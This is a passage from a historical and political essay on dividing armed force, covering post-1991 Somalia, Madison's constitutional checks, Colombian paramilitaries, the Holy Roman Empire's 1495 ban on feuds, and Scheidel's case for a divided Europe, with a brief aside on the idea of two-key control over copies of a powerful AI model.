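Somalia provides some evidence on how people fare without a central government. Mohamed Siad Barre took power there in a coup in 1969 and ruled for 21 years. His government nationalised the land and made "gossip" a capital offence. By the end of the 1980s, it was spending 90 per cent of its recurrent budget on the military and administration. Armed clan factions drove him out in January 1991, and no successor gained control of the country.

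In *Better off stateless* (2007), the economist Peter Leeson compared the last five years of Barre's government with the years from 2000 to 2005, using all 18 development indicators for which he could find figures from both periods. Fourteen had improved, adult literacy and school enrolment had fallen, and access to water had not changed. Recorded average income had also fallen, but Leeson counted the change as unclear because he thought factory managers had exaggerated the earlier output and much of it had been military hardware. The table gives ten of the 18 indicators.

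| Indicator | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People living on less than $1 a day (%) | 60 | 43 |
| People with access to a health facility (%) | 28 | 55 |
| People with access to sanitation (%) | 18 | 26 |
| People with access to water (%) | 29 | 29 |
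| Income per person (constant $, adjusted for prices) | 836 | 600 |
| Adult literacy (%) | 24 | 19 |
| School enrolment (%) | 12.9 | 7.5 |

Clans kept order through customary law and compensation payments, and businessmen paid for sharia courts that had their own militias. This is closer to Long's scheme than most historical cases, but differs greatly in that Somalis were born into their clans and could not easily switch. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh (2008) found in *Somalia after state collapse* that herders, who had traditional ways of settling disputes, generally did well. Only 13 per cent of livestock traders surveyed in 1998 thought security was a bigger problem than in 1990. Farmers in the river valleys, many from a minority that other Somalis looked down on, fared much worse. Much of the fighting took place on their land, and warlords often seized their property.

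Leeson's count of 14 improvements also gives equal weight to changes of very unequal importance. Three of the 14 are increases in radios, telephones and televisions, which were spreading in much of the world. Another is a fall in the share of babies with low birth weight from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The second figure is far below the rate in any rich country and is almost certainly an error. Chatham House, a British research institute, noted in a paper on piracy that conventional data on Somalia's economy had been lacking since 1989. Powell and colleagues urge "extreme caution" with all such figures.

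The comparison also leaves out the worst of the anarchy. War and drought killed 300,000 Somalis in the year after the collapse, and Leeson acknowledges that his later period does not cover that time. But the war was part of the harm done by losing the state. If Somalia had 400,000 births a year, the fall in infant mortality would save about 15,000 children a year, and it would take 20 years to save as many people as died in that first year.

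Barre's rule is also a very low baseline. Leeson accepts this and says that a constitutionally limited government might do more for Somalia than statelessness. But he argues that such a government was not available, because any faction that captured the state would probably use it against the others. Barre's finances fit Tilly's worry about foreign patrons. In 1987, aid paid for more than 70 per cent of his government's operating budget, so he had little need to bargain with his subjects.

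Money from abroad affects the comparison in both directions. Foreign aid fell from 58 per cent of national income in the mid-1980s to about 9 per cent, which makes the later improvements more impressive, and Leeson reasonably blames part of the decline in schooling on this loss. But by then Somalis abroad were sending home between $500 million and $1 billion a year. Leeson answers that Barre had outlawed the informal system for transferring such money, so the state's collapse helped the payments grow. Most of the senders, however, earned the money in countries with working governments.

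He compared Somalia with its neighbours to see whether it would have improved anyway. Somali life expectancy rose by 5 per cent, while in Kenya and Djibouti it fell by about 15 per cent. AIDS explains much of the fall in Kenya, so Kenya is a doubtful guide to what a Somali government would have achieved. Ethiopia is a better comparison, since it also lost a brutal dictator in 1991 but got a new government in his place. Life expectancy rose by 9 per cent there, infant mortality fell by more than in Somalia, and access to sanitation grew several times as fast. The end of a predatory government may have helped both countries, whether or not another government followed.

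Powell and colleagues, who are also sympathetic to markets, conclude that Somalia improved relative to other African countries but did not develop the thriving economy that anarcho-capitalists predict. That seems about right. The evidence makes it plausible that some governments are worse than none, but it doesn't show that having no government is better than having an ordinary one.

What happened next looks rather like Nozick's prediction. In 2006 the sharia courts and their militias, in a loose coalition with clerics and business leaders, took control of Mogadishu and became what Powell and colleagues call a de facto government in parts of the south. Ethiopia invaded that December, overthrew them and installed a rival government in the capital. Opposition to that government had already increased support for the courts, so market competition was not the only cause of their rise.

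### If weapons are decisive

For 15 years after Barre fell, no Somali faction could defeat all the others. Leeson describes a "delicate equilibrium of power" and says that the three worst outbreaks of renewed fighting came with the three most forceful attempts to set up a government. He blames the attempts, but the factions fought because each feared being destroyed by a rival that gained control of a state, which is the distrust Hobbes described. The relative peace depended on no faction coming close to a decisive lead.

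Long's argument depends on this too. His agencies avoid war because it is drawn out and expensive for both sides. An agency with a weapon that could win in an afternoon would spend little on the war, and it could use the losers' property to cut its fees. Its customers would have little reason to leave, and soon it would have no competitors. Huemer's argument depends on people being roughly equal in strength, which they no longer are once someone has a decisive weapon.

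An anarchist can fairly reply that such a weapon also makes the monopolist more frightening, since his subjects could no longer resist him. This strengthens Locke's objection but does not make rivalry last. A defender of armed rivalry under these conditions would have to show that defences keep up with attacks, that a party can still do ruinous damage after it has been hit, or that the weaker parties can combine against the leader in time. One of these would have to hold every year, because a single complete victory ends the rivalry. If the chance of such a victory were only 1 per cent a year, the rivalry would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century.

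## The case for dividing force under shared rules

Some writers want there to be enough force to stop private war, but want control of it divided so that no single person or body can direct it all. They worry that a monopolist may turn on his subjects, and also that armed rivals may fight until one of them becomes a monopolist.

### Madison's two governments

James Madison helped write the US Constitution and defended it in newspaper essays. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), he started from the same point as Hobbes, that the founders of a government must first "enable the government to controul the governed". They must then make the government control itself. Madison thought elections were the main way to do this, but not enough on their own. Each branch also needed the means to resist the others, and as little say as possible over the others' members and their pay. He wrote that "Ambition must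 be made to counteract ambition", so that a president who wants to keep his power will resist a Congress that tries to take it, even if power is all he cares about.

The Constitution also divided control of armed force. Congress raises the army, pays for it and declares war, while the president commands it. The states kept militias of part-time citizen soldiers and appointed their officers, although Congress could call the militias into national service.

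Critics feared that the federal army would crush the states. In *The Federalist 46* (1788), Madison replied that no country could keep more than 1 per cent of its people in a standing army, which for the United States meant 25,000 to 30,000 men. Nearly half a million militiamen would oppose them, outnumbering them by at least 16 to one. He also thought the people of Europe might fail to overthrow their kings even if they had guns, because they had no local governments of their own to organise them. Americans had such governments. They would also have to elect traitors for years, and keep paying for the army, before a tyrant could use it against them.

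This was a reasonable calculation when both sides carried muskets. But if better weapons made each regular soldier worth 20 militiamen, 30,000 regulars could match 600,000 militiamen. Militiamen were already less effective than regulars in Madison's time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding the Creation of the U.S. Armed Forces* (2007) concludes that citizen-soldiers alone could not have beaten a professional army in the Revolutionary War, and that the Americans needed both militia and regulars to win.

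### Deudney on anarchy and hierarchy

The political scientist Daniel Deudney turned this tradition into a general theory. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argued that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy, in which nothing restrains their neighbours, and hierarchy, in which nothing restrains their ruler. He called the alternative "negarchy", an order in which the parties belong to common institutions and can stop one another from acting.

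How large such an order must be depends on weapons. Two families in the same village may need a common authority that two kingdoms could do without if their armies took weeks to reach each other. Deudney thinks that as weapons reach further and destroy more, people need mutual restraint over a larger area. He believes this area now covers the whole world, and he favours a world government whose members restrain one another.

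His main historical example is the early United States. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), he argued that the American union between 1787 and 1861 was neither a state in Weber's sense, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor a group of independent states, because its members had given up too much of their freedom to act. Its founders had reason to fear both extremes. They had just fought a king, but they had also seen that soldiers who are free to disobey a tyrant can disobey a lawful government, when militia in Massachusetts refused to put down a rebellion of debtors led by Daniel Shays.

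The system ended in civil war when eleven states tried to leave the union. The fighting killed more than 600,000 soldiers, about 2 per cent of the population. Hobbes would have expected something like this. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, held that the people of each state were still sovereign, while Daniel Webster of Massachusetts thought a national majority was. No court or assembly had enough authority with both sides to settle the question, and state militias gave the seceding states the beginnings of an army.

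Slavery was the main cause of the conflict, so the division of force was only partly to blame. The system had also prevented a major war between the states for more than 70 years. But it depended on a balance between slave states and free states, and because each state had two seats in the Senate, every new state in the west threatened to give one side an advantage. The bargains between armed families that North and Wallis describe break down for the same reason when one family outgrows the others.

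I think a more serious objection to Deudney's example is that the restraint was mutual only among those who had a share of power. Four million enslaved people had no veto, and their owners used states' rights to protect slavery from a national majority. Native Americans were also outside the arrangement, and Deudney himself mentions the union's many aggressions against them.

After 1865, the federal government was clearly stronger than any state, yet Congress, the president and the courts still shared authority over its forces. States kept troops, but the federal government could take command of them. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used his state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent in the army. Madison had wanted state militias to be a match for the federal government, but the students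 benefited because the Arkansas Guard was not.

### A strong society as well as a strong state

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson doubt that constitutional design can be the main check on powerful people. They begin *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) with the ancient story of Gilgamesh, a king who oppressed his city. The gods created a double, Enkidu, to restrain him, much as Madison wanted one ambitious official to restrain another. The two fought, became friends and went on adventures together. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that powerful people may join forces, so ordinary people have to be able to restrain them.

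They describe three kinds of state, each named after Hobbes's *Leviathan*. Where the state is absent, people may live in fear of one another, or under customs so strict that hardly anyone can get ahead. The Tiv of Nigeria, for instance, used accusations of witchcraft against people who were becoming too powerful. A despotic state can keep order, but its subjects can't influence what it does. Under the third kind, the "shackled" Leviathan, organised citizens keep the state under control.

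*The Narrow Corridor* argues that state and society have to grow in power together. If the state gets too far ahead, it becomes despotic, and if society does, the state may be too weak to enforce anything. The "corridor" is the space between these outcomes. Each side can make the other stronger. Citizens who trust their ability to remove a government will let it collect more taxes and employ more police, and as the government takes on more, they have more reason to organise parties, unions and newspapers to watch it. This is the book's "Red Queen effect", named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay where she is.

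A society can restrain a powerful man without using an army. In ancient Athens, citizens could vote once a year to exile such a man for ten years, before he had committed any crime. This check is quite different from Madison's half a million militiamen, and it may matter more in countries where the army could easily defeat a crowd. But it works only if soldiers won't defend the man whom citizens vote to exile.

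The theory is hard to test because it rests mostly on case histories, where it is easy to judge that a society was strong enough just because its state turned out well. Without a measure of society's power that does not depend on the outcome, the theory cannot predict anything. It is more useful as a warning that a constitution that restrains one government may fail to restrain a much more powerful one.

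### Colombia's useful paramilitaries

Colombia's experience suggests that an elected government may prefer to leave alone some armed groups it does not control, though Madison and Hobbes both assumed it would want to defeat them. The country became richer, better educated and more urban over the twentieth century, but its state never gained a monopoly of force. Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos argued in *The Monopoly of Violence* (2013) that politicians' incentives contribute to such failures, as do poverty and rough terrain, which people often blame. Right-wing paramilitaries, which landowners and drug traffickers had built up against left-wing guerrillas, could deliver votes to politicians whose policies they liked.

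A simplified version of their model shows how this affects a government's decision. Suppose a country has 20 equal regions, and in one of them the ruling party would get 40 per cent of a free vote but gets 70 per cent because paramilitaries threaten voters. If the government cleared them out, the party would lose 30 points there, or 1.5 points nationally. If that lowers its chance of re-election by 1.5 points and holding office is worth 400 units to it, the expected loss is 6 units. It will act only if the benefits of order, minus the costs of fighting, are worth more than 6 units. If the party would instead get 60 per cent of a free vote in that region, it would lose only 10 points there, and it would act if the net benefits were worth more than 2 units.

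To see whether paramilitaries had affected real elections, the researchers counted paramilitary attacks in each municipality between 1997 and 2001 and compared the quarter of municipalities with the highest attack rates to the rest. Paramilitary leaders and politicians had signed a secret pact in 2001. From the 2002 election onwards, new parties, many of them linked to the paramilitaries, won about 16 percentage points more of the vote in the high-attack areas than the earlier pattern would suggest. Before 2001, such parties had averaged about 25 per cent of the vote. Controlling for geography, poverty and earlier political leanings reduced the difference to 12 points in 2002 and 8 in 2006.

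The presidential vote changed too. Álvaro Uribe's vote share in 2006 exceeded the 1998 winner's by 11 points more in high-attack areas than in the rest of the country. With controls, the difference was between 4 and 6 points.

The researchers then looked at 319 municipalities where paramilitaries had been active before the 2002 election. Attacks after the election tended to be more frequent where Uribe had done well, especially if the previous conservative president had done badly there, which is where the model predicts that forced votes would be most valuable. An extra 10 points for Uribe went with 0.014 more attacks per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 0.21 in municipalities with paramilitaries. That link was statistically weak. The extra effect where his predecessor had done badly was clearer, and it did not appear when the researchers ran the same test on earlier years.

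None of this proves that Uribe protected the paramilitaries. Acemoglu and colleagues found no direct evidence of a formal alliance, and Uribe later extradited 14 paramilitary leaders. The researchers also could not rule out that voters in these areas had changed their minds, although reports of coercion make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In one town, a commander drew the names of two councillors from a bag and said he would kill them, along with other people chosen at random, if his candidate lost.

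By May 2009, almost a third of Colombia's legislators had faced prosecution or investigation over such links. The supreme court had led most of these cases, and the constitution made it hard for politicians to control the higher courts. This supports Madison's belief in independent branches. But the paramilitaries had also divided force, and they gave no one the protection Madison expected from the states. People under their control could not punish a bad government at the polls, so parties had less reason to offer them anything.

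Similarly, in the United States from 1877 until the 1960s, national politicians left the southern states free to disenfranchise and terrorise black citizens in exchange for the support of southern legislators. Franklin Roosevelt declined to back an anti-lynching bill because southerners held powerful positions in Congress and would have blocked his other bills. Local governments can resist a tyrant in the capital, as Madison hoped, but they can also tyrannise their own citizens, and national politicians may find it convenient not to interfere.

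### One weapon, several keys

Critics mainly object that divided force is slow, that it invites civil war, and that it may be impossible with a weapon that cannot be split.

The English Civil War is the usual example of the danger that dividing force will lead to war. In 1642, the king and Parliament both claimed the right to command the militia. Hobbes blamed shared power for the war. The Journal of the American Revolution's *Standing Armies* (2018) discusses the parliamentary writer Henry Parker, who instead blamed a king who could raise his own guard, stop Parliament from keeping a militia and answer to nobody. The two writers disagreed about who should have given way, but both accounts suggest that it is dangerous for two bodies to claim the same soldiers with no accepted rule about which one the soldiers should obey.

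The American founders also thought about speed. According to *The Philadelphian system*, they considered having two executives, like the consuls of ancient Rome, but remembered that Rome had lost an army under divided command at the battle of Cannae. They chose a single commander-in-chief and left the decision to go to war with Congress. An army can fight under one general even if many people had to agree to send it. In practice, this division has weakened. American troops fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without a declaration of war, although Congress authorised force in the last two.

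The objection that some weapons cannot be split is the most important one for superintelligence. Thirteen states with muskets can balance one another, but if each had a powerful enough weapon, any one of them could destroy the country. Defenders of divided force can reply that authority over the weapon's use should be divided instead, much as a bank can require two managers to open its vault.

Suppose each possible holder of a weapon has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to misuse it and a 5 per cent chance of failing to act when the country needs them to. Suppose also that the holders decide independently.

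| Arrangement | Chance of misuse | Chance that nobody can act when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 5% |
| Three holders, each with a weapon | 27% | 0.01% |
| One weapon, all three must agree | 0.1% | 14% |
| One weapon, any two must agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |

Giving all three people a weapon nearly triples the risk of misuse, although this figure leaves out the chance that they would deter one another. Requiring all three to agree makes misuse very unlikely but leaves the country undefended in one emergency out of seven. Requiring any two to agree makes both misuse and a failure to defend the country less likely than they are with a single holder. So dividing authority does not always weaken defence, at least if there is time to reach two people. Governments don't always divide it, even for their deadliest weapons. An American president, for example, can order a nuclear launch without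 anyone else's consent.

These figures depend heavily on the three holders being independent. If all three belong to the same party or owe their jobs to the same person, the chance of misuse may be close to 10 per cent again, whatever the rules require. Enkidu was created as a check on Gilgamesh but became his friend. Madison wanted the branches to have little say in one another's appointments so that they would stay independent.

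The rules also have to bind whoever physically holds the weapon. Fletcher (2023) counts 48 American state constitutions that put the military under "strict subordination" to the civil power, but a clause cannot stop a general whose soldiers will follow him. A two-key lock is better because it works even against the person guarding it. With AI, the lock would have to cover every copy of the model, since anyone who stole an unlocked copy and had the computers to run it could use the whole weapon without either key.

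## Whether courts came from monopoly or from armed rivals

Aschenbrenner told Patel that Americans don't keep nuclear weapons in check by giving each state its own arsenal, then offered the Landfrieden as an early example of a better approach. The example is odd because the princes and cities of the Holy Roman Empire had their own arsenals when the Empire permanently banned feuds in 1495, and they kept them for the next three centuries. If the Empire's courts worked, they worked without a monopoly of force, at least above the level of the individual principality.

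### A lawful way to fight

Foreigners often took German feuds for plain robbery. In *The Feud in Early Modern Germany* (2011), Zmora quotes a Roman cardinal who called all Germany "a gang of bandits". The chronicler Philippe de Commynes found it almost incredible that a man with a single valet would defy a whole city and then rob it with 20 or 30 horsemen from a small castle on a rock.

In 1939, the Austrian historian Otto Brunner argued that such observers had misunderstood the feud, which was a lawful way to pursue a claim if the noble first tried to settle the quarrel peacefully and then sent his opponent a challenge well before attacking. Medieval lords had no sovereign whose word was law. They appealed to old custom, under which even a feud against a king could be lawful. Brunner traced this right to ancient Germanic households, in line with the racial thinking of the 1930s. Few historians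 now accept that origin, but *The Noble Feud in the Later Middle Ages* (Kaminsky, 2002) cites a review which found that most scholarship still favoured Brunner's view that nobles had a right to feud.

Kaminsky bases his account of the rules mainly on French customs, which differed little from the German ones. After sending his challenge, the attacker had to wait 40 days, although his opponent could strike at once. After that, the attacker could damage his opponent's property until the opponent gave in, but he was not supposed to kill anyone, wreck the house or cut down trees and vines. Clergy, women, children and distant pilgrims were exempt. The two sides made peace by eating and drinking together, and afterwards neither could sue over anything the other had done within the rules.

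Feuders often ignored these limits, and peasants suffered most. Nobles had to go on living beside one another and cared about their reputations, so they preferred to attack an enemy's tenants and barns. The historian Gadi Algazi concluded that lords as a class were running a protection racket much like the one Tilly described, since peasants needed a lord only because other lords kept raiding them. Zmora reports that critics have found serious problems in this model. Even so, the law of the feud helped nobles much more than peasants.

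### What the estates agreed at Worms

In 1495, King Maximilian I met the imperial estates at Worms. These were the princes, prelates, nobles and cities with a place in the Empire's political order. Maximilian needed help against the Turks, and the estates wanted peace at home and a supreme court that he did not control. According to Baumbach's *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495*, kings had announced restrictions on feuding several times since 1467, but the ban issued at Worms was the first permanent one.

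*Imperial Reform (1495)*, from German History in Documents and Images, contains a translation of Maximilian's proclamation, which forbade people of every rank to make war on one another, declare feuds or shelter anyone who did. Anyone with a quarrel had to take it to court. Anyone who broke the peace fell under the imperial ban, which let others seize him and his goods without legal liability, and his fiefs went back to his feudal lord.

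Ranieri (2012), in *Reichskammergericht (Imperial Chamber Court)*, describes the new court mainly as compensation for the loss of the right to feud. From 1507, the estates nominated candidates, and the emperor appointed the judges. Powerful men with soldiers had traded the right to feud for a court whose judges they helped to choose. This was the kind of bargain that North and Wallis describe between armed families, and it brought law to the elite long before anyone had consolidated control of the Empire's armies.

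The court had no army. If a peace-breaker had a fortress or strong friends, the victim or the chief judge had to ask the king and an annual assembly of the estates to send help. A new tax, the Common Penny, was supposed to pay for this help and for defence against the Turks. Parish priests collected the money, and the king appointed only one of the seven treasurers who guarded it. The tax failed, and the estates abandoned it for good after 1544. They went back to supplying money for fixed numbers of cavalry and infantry, so the Empire never had a reliable income to pay for its own army.

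Enforcement instead fell to the imperial circles, regional groups of estates that took their final form in 1512. Under an ordinance of 1555, each circle was to have a colonel, usually one of its own princes, who would carry out judgments with troops from the members. If these troops were too weak, he was to call on neighbouring circles. The system needed repeated repair, and in 1654 the imperial assembly ordered the circles to fill their colonels' posts by 1 September (also translated in German History in Documents and Images).

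This arrangement could deal with weak offenders much more easily than strong ones. If a circle could raise 10,000 men and a rebellious knight had 200, his neighbours could punish him at little risk to themselves. But if a prince commanded 5,000 of those men, his neighbours would have to fight an equal force, and each would want the others to do the fighting.

### Feuds after the ban

Zmora studied 278 noble feuds in Franconia, a region of small territories around Nuremberg. Most took place between 1460 and 1520, a rate of between four and five a year. In his account, feuds against princes peaked in the early sixteenth century, after the ban on feuding, because princes were then trying to extend their rule over nobles who thought themselves free. Noble feuding fell steeply after 1520.

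Carroll (2012), in *Review of Hillay Zmora, 'The Feud in Early Modern Germany'*, questions how much these figures show. He asks who compiled the files and who decided what counted as a feud, and notes that feuding did not decline in the same way among other classes. Historians working from fragmentary records have found many peasant feuds that are missing from the main archives.

The feuds of Götz von Berlichingen, a Franconian knight, show how enforcement worked. He fought Nuremberg and the bishop of Bamberg from 1512 to 1514. Emperor Maximilian put him under the imperial ban for robbing merchants but lifted it when he paid a large sum. Götz was soon feuding with the archbishop of Mainz, and he died at home in his eighties.

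Franz von Sickingen was more ambitious. *State and Nobility in Early Modern Germany* (1998), an earlier book by Zmora, describes a dialogue of the period in which Sickingen, alongside the writer Ulrich von Hutten, argues with a merchant who denies that nobles have any authority of their own to declare feuds. In 1522, Sickingen raised an army of thousands, declared a feud against the archbishop of Trier and besieged the archbishop's city, but failed to take it. The next spring, while the emperor was in Spain, the archbishop and two allied princes brought cannon to Sickingen's castle at Landstuhl, broke its walls in about a week and found him dying of his wounds. That summer, the Swabian League, an armed alliance of southern princes, nobles and cities, destroyed 23 castles belonging to knights in Franconia. Carroll uses the League to illustrate a paradox, since it kept the peace among its members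 while feuding with outsiders.

Wilhelm von Grumbach's feud with the bishops of Würzburg lasted until 1567. His men killed one bishop in 1558, and he captured the city of Würzburg in 1563. After the emperor outlawed him, he took refuge at Gotha with Duke John Frederick of Saxony. The Elector Augustus, from a rival branch of the duke's family, led the army that enforced the ban. He took Gotha, had Grumbach executed and sent John Frederick to prison for life. Enforcing the ban also let Augustus get rid of a relative who wanted his title.

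The last great knightly feud took 72 years and a siege to end, and private violence continued after that. *Rethinking the Feud* (2023), a chapter by Carroll, describes a new wave of elite violence that began in the late sixteenth century, peaked in the 1610s and came under control only in the early eighteenth. Carroll's two accounts also differ on the effect of lawsuits. In 2012, he wrote that a boom in litigation had ended the old legal feud, but by 2023 he took the boom after 1555 as a sign of growing conflict. Both could be true if enemies went to court as well as fighting.

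### Monopolies inside the Empire

A defender of Aschenbrenner can reply that the monopoly grew within the princes' territories rather than across the empire. The emperor never disarmed Saxony, but its elector disarmed his own nobles, and most Germans lived under a prince. The Deutschlandmuseum, a German history museum, similarly presents the ban of 1495 as the start of a process towards a state monopoly on violence.

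Some evidence supports this theory. Carroll mentions that Franconia was more violent than Saxony. Saxony had strong rulers with large territories, while bishops, a margrave, the city of Nuremberg and independent knights all competed in Franconia. Cannon also helped rulers who sought a monopoly on force. A stone castle had once let a minor lord hold out for months, but few minor lords could afford siege guns or walls strong enough to resist them.

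The Franconian knights themselves are harder to classify. Many never became subjects of a territorial prince. They answered directly to the emperor until the Empire's last years and formed associations to regulate their own quarrels, yet they mostly stopped feuding. They may have stopped because they preferred lawsuits, or because they feared their neighbours, who had ruined 23 castles. Either way, several stronger powers surrounded them, and no single one ruled them all.

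The reply also does not explain what restrained the princes once they had their local monopolies. The imperial courts were part of that restraint, because subjects could use them to sue their own ruler. These cases were slow and often ended in settlements, but Ranieri thinks they confined rulers to imperial law and limited absolutism. Emperors granted some territories privileges that restricted appeals, but the Chamber Court could still hear complaints that a local court had refused or delayed a judgment. In the early eighteenth century, the nobles of Mecklenburg complained to the Aulic Council, the Empire's other supreme court, about Duke Karl Leopold, who was taxing them illegally to pay for his army. Troops from Hanover and Brunswick marched in and stopped him, and the emperor later suspended him from government.

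Karl Leopold had a monopoly on force in Mecklenburg, and he obeyed the law only when other armed princes made him. Aschenbrenner relies on institutions inside the state to restrain its government, but in the Holy Roman Empire, outsiders with armies did much of this.

They could not do it to everyone. When Frederick the Great of Prussia invaded Saxony in 1756, the imperial assembly voted to act against him for breaking the peace. In November 1757, he routed the Empire's army and its French allies at Rossbach in less than two hours, with about half as many men.

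### What the Thirty Years' War supports

The war that began in 1618, which killed millions of people, is the obvious evidence against a peace that depends on armed estates. The Reformation had split the estates into Catholics and Protestants, and neither side trusted the other to enforce the law fairly. In 1607, the emperor outlawed the mostly Protestant city of Donauwörth after attacks on Catholic processions. A Protestant prince led the Swabian circle, to which the city belonged, so the emperor had the Catholic duke of Bavaria punish the city instead. The duke occupied Donauwörth and kept it, supposedly until somebody paid his costs. Protestant princes walked out of the next imperial assembly and formed an armed alliance, and Catholics soon formed their own.

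The Habsburgs treated the Bohemian nobles' revolt of 1618 as a breach of the public peace. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, they branded their opponents as outlaws, which also gave allies such as Bavaria a legal excuse to take those opponents' lands and titles. The judges had no soldiers, so whoever supplied them could use a judgment for his own ends.

The other side can point to what Emperor Ferdinand II did when he was winning. By 1629 he had the strongest army in Germany, under his general Wallenstein, and was closer to a monopoly of force than any other emperor of the period. He ordered Protestants to return all the church lands they had taken since 1552. Even Catholic princes were frightened enough to make him dismiss Wallenstein the next year. On this reading, the war lasted so long partly because the emperor tried to gain a monopoly of force and others, including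 Sweden and France, resisted.

Before the war, the Empire had no general civil war from 1555 to 1618. France, which had a much stronger tradition of royal authority, fought eight civil wars over religion between 1562 and 1598. The French monarchy is not a fair example of monopoly, since great nobles on both sides had their own armies. But the comparison suggests that a pact among armed parties can keep the peace for two generations, and that a king who claims supreme power but has too few soldiers may do worse.

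Both readings of the war are partly right. The agreement of 1555 failed to contain distrust between two religious blocs, each large enough to fight the other. But the settlement of 1648 left the princes' armies in place rather than creating a monopoly. It also confirmed the princes' right to make alliances and gave Catholics and Protestants equal weight in disputes over religion. The Empire lasted another 158 years on those terms.

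### England, Japan and Iceland

Magna Carta is the best-known case of armed men forcing a ruler to accept legal limits. In 1215, rebel barons captured London and made King John promise not to imprison a free man without the lawful judgment of his peers or the law of the land. They did not expect him to keep his word, so clause 61 let a committee of 25 barons seize his castles and lands if he failed to correct a breach.

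That clause turned armed rivalry into a procedure, but it lasted only weeks before the pope annulled the charter at John's request. Civil war followed. John died in 1216, and the men who governed for his young son reissued the charter without clause 61. The version that entered English law dates from 1225, when the king confirmed it in return for a tax. The threat of rebellion first won the limits, but the king's need for money did more to preserve them. This fits Tilly's view that rulers concede rights to people whose taxes they need.

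The barons also wanted to keep royal justice. They demanded that the king's judges visit every county four times a year, because English royal courts were already useful to landowners. Those courts came from monopoly to the extent that John's father had built them by taking cases from local lords. Armed rivals then made the king answerable to law.

Japan, by contrast, moved toward a monopoly. In 1588, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, a general who had beaten most of his rivals, ordered farmers to hand over their swords, spears, bows and guns. He told them the metal would go into a great statue of the Buddha and so benefit them in the next life. He also forbade regional lords to wage private wars, and in 1590 he defeated the Hojo, the last great family to resist him. His family soon lost power to the Tokugawa. Apart from a final siege in 1615 and a large rebellion in 1637, Japan then had peace until the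 mid-nineteenth century.

This strongly supports the claim that superior force can end private war. Tokugawa magistrates also settled many ordinary disputes. But Japan had no national assembly, elections or independent court where a lord could bring a complaint against the shogun. The shogun could confiscate a lord's lands or move him across the country. Even this monopoly was incomplete, because about 250 lords kept their own warriors. The shogun controlled these lords partly by holding their families hostage in his capital. Peace within Japan also did not prevent war abroad. Two years after defeating the Hojo, Hideyoshi sent more than 150,000 men to invade Korea.

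Medieval Iceland had courts but almost no state. From about 930, Icelanders met every summer at an assembly, the Althing, where chieftains made law and panels of farmers judged cases. No official carried out the judgments. A winner had to collect compensation or hunt down an outlaw himself, and if he was too weak, he could hand his claim to someone stronger. Farmers could choose which chieftain to follow, at least in principle, which is why market anarchists often cite Iceland as a working example of competing protectors.

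The system lasted about 300 years, long enough to show that courts can exist without a monopoly, but the way it ended supports Nozick. A few families gradually acquired most of the chieftaincies, which their owners could sell or give away. Once only a handful of large rivals remained, farmers had little choice of protector, and the feuds of the thirteenth century became civil wars. Between 1262 and 1264, the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler, partly to get peace.

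These four cases weaken the idea that monopoly comes first and that courts and plural institutions grow out of it. The Icelanders had courts but no monopoly, the Japanese had something close to a monopoly that no institutions restrained, and the English barons won their charter by fighting the king. In none of the four did a ruler accept legal limits on himself when nobody could threaten him or refuse to pay him. Four cases cannot establish a general rule of history, though, particularly since people remember them because they are striking.

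### Scheidel on the benefits of a divided Europe

The historian Walter Scheidel makes a larger claim for rivalry in *Escape from Rome* (2019). He thinks Europe's failure to reunite after Rome fell was a necessary condition for modern economic growth, though not the only one. He estimates that the Roman Empire at its height ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people, and no later state ruled nearly as large a share. China also broke up many times, but a new empire usually put most of it back together.

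His argument begins with the weakness of kings after Rome. As Roman taxation decayed, rulers paid their followers in land, which gave the followers their own incomes and soldiers. Bishops and towns also gained independence. Kings had to bargain with all these groups for war money, as in Tilly's account, and the meetings grew into parliaments and estates. Constant war between kingdoms made the bargaining permanent. Merchants and scholars were also protected because they could move to another country if their ruler treated them badly.

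Division also meant that no single ruler could stop an idea everywhere. Portugal, for example, turned Columbus down before Castile paid for his voyage. If each ruler has a 20 per cent chance of backing a strange new project, then having ten independent rulers instead of one emperor raises the chance that at least one backs it from 20 per cent to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent.

Scheidel tests his account by asking what it would have taken to rebuild the empire. He considers the emperor Justinian, the Arab conquests, Charlemagne, the Mongols, the Habsburgs and Napoleon, among others, and finds that history would have had to change a great deal for any of them to succeed. The exercise is useful, but nobody can test the alternatives, and a historian who knows the outcome may find it hard to take them seriously.

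One objection is that India and Southeast Asia also had many competing states for long periods without industrialising, and Europe itself was poor for centuries after Rome fell. Scheidel answers that the kind of division mattered, because Europe's states were durable, similar in strength and full of organised groups that could bargain with rulers. That may be right, but then rivalry among states explains less of Europe's industrialisation, because those groups explain part of it.

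Other historians look to geography and empire. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest parts of China were about as well off as the richest parts of Europe until around 1750, and that Britain pulled ahead because it had conveniently located coal and land in the Americas. Scheidel can reply that competition drove Europeans overseas. If so, the enslavement of Africans and the conquest of Indigenous Americans count among the harms of that competition.

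Rivalry did not reliably produce representative government either. It helped the English parliament, but Prussia's rulers used the danger of war to build a standing army and push their estates aside. In Poland, nobles had so much power that a single member of parliament could end a session and cancel its decisions. They could restrain their king, but they couldn't agree to pay for an adequate army, and between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole country among themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson would say that Poland's society had become stronger than its state.

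The most important qualification is that the competing states Scheidel describes increasingly had monopolies on armed force at home. Eighteenth-century Britain competed fiercely with France, but its lords no longer had private armies, and it collected taxes more effectively than France did. Its success is evidence for competition between constrained states, not for private armies within a state or a single state that rules all the others.

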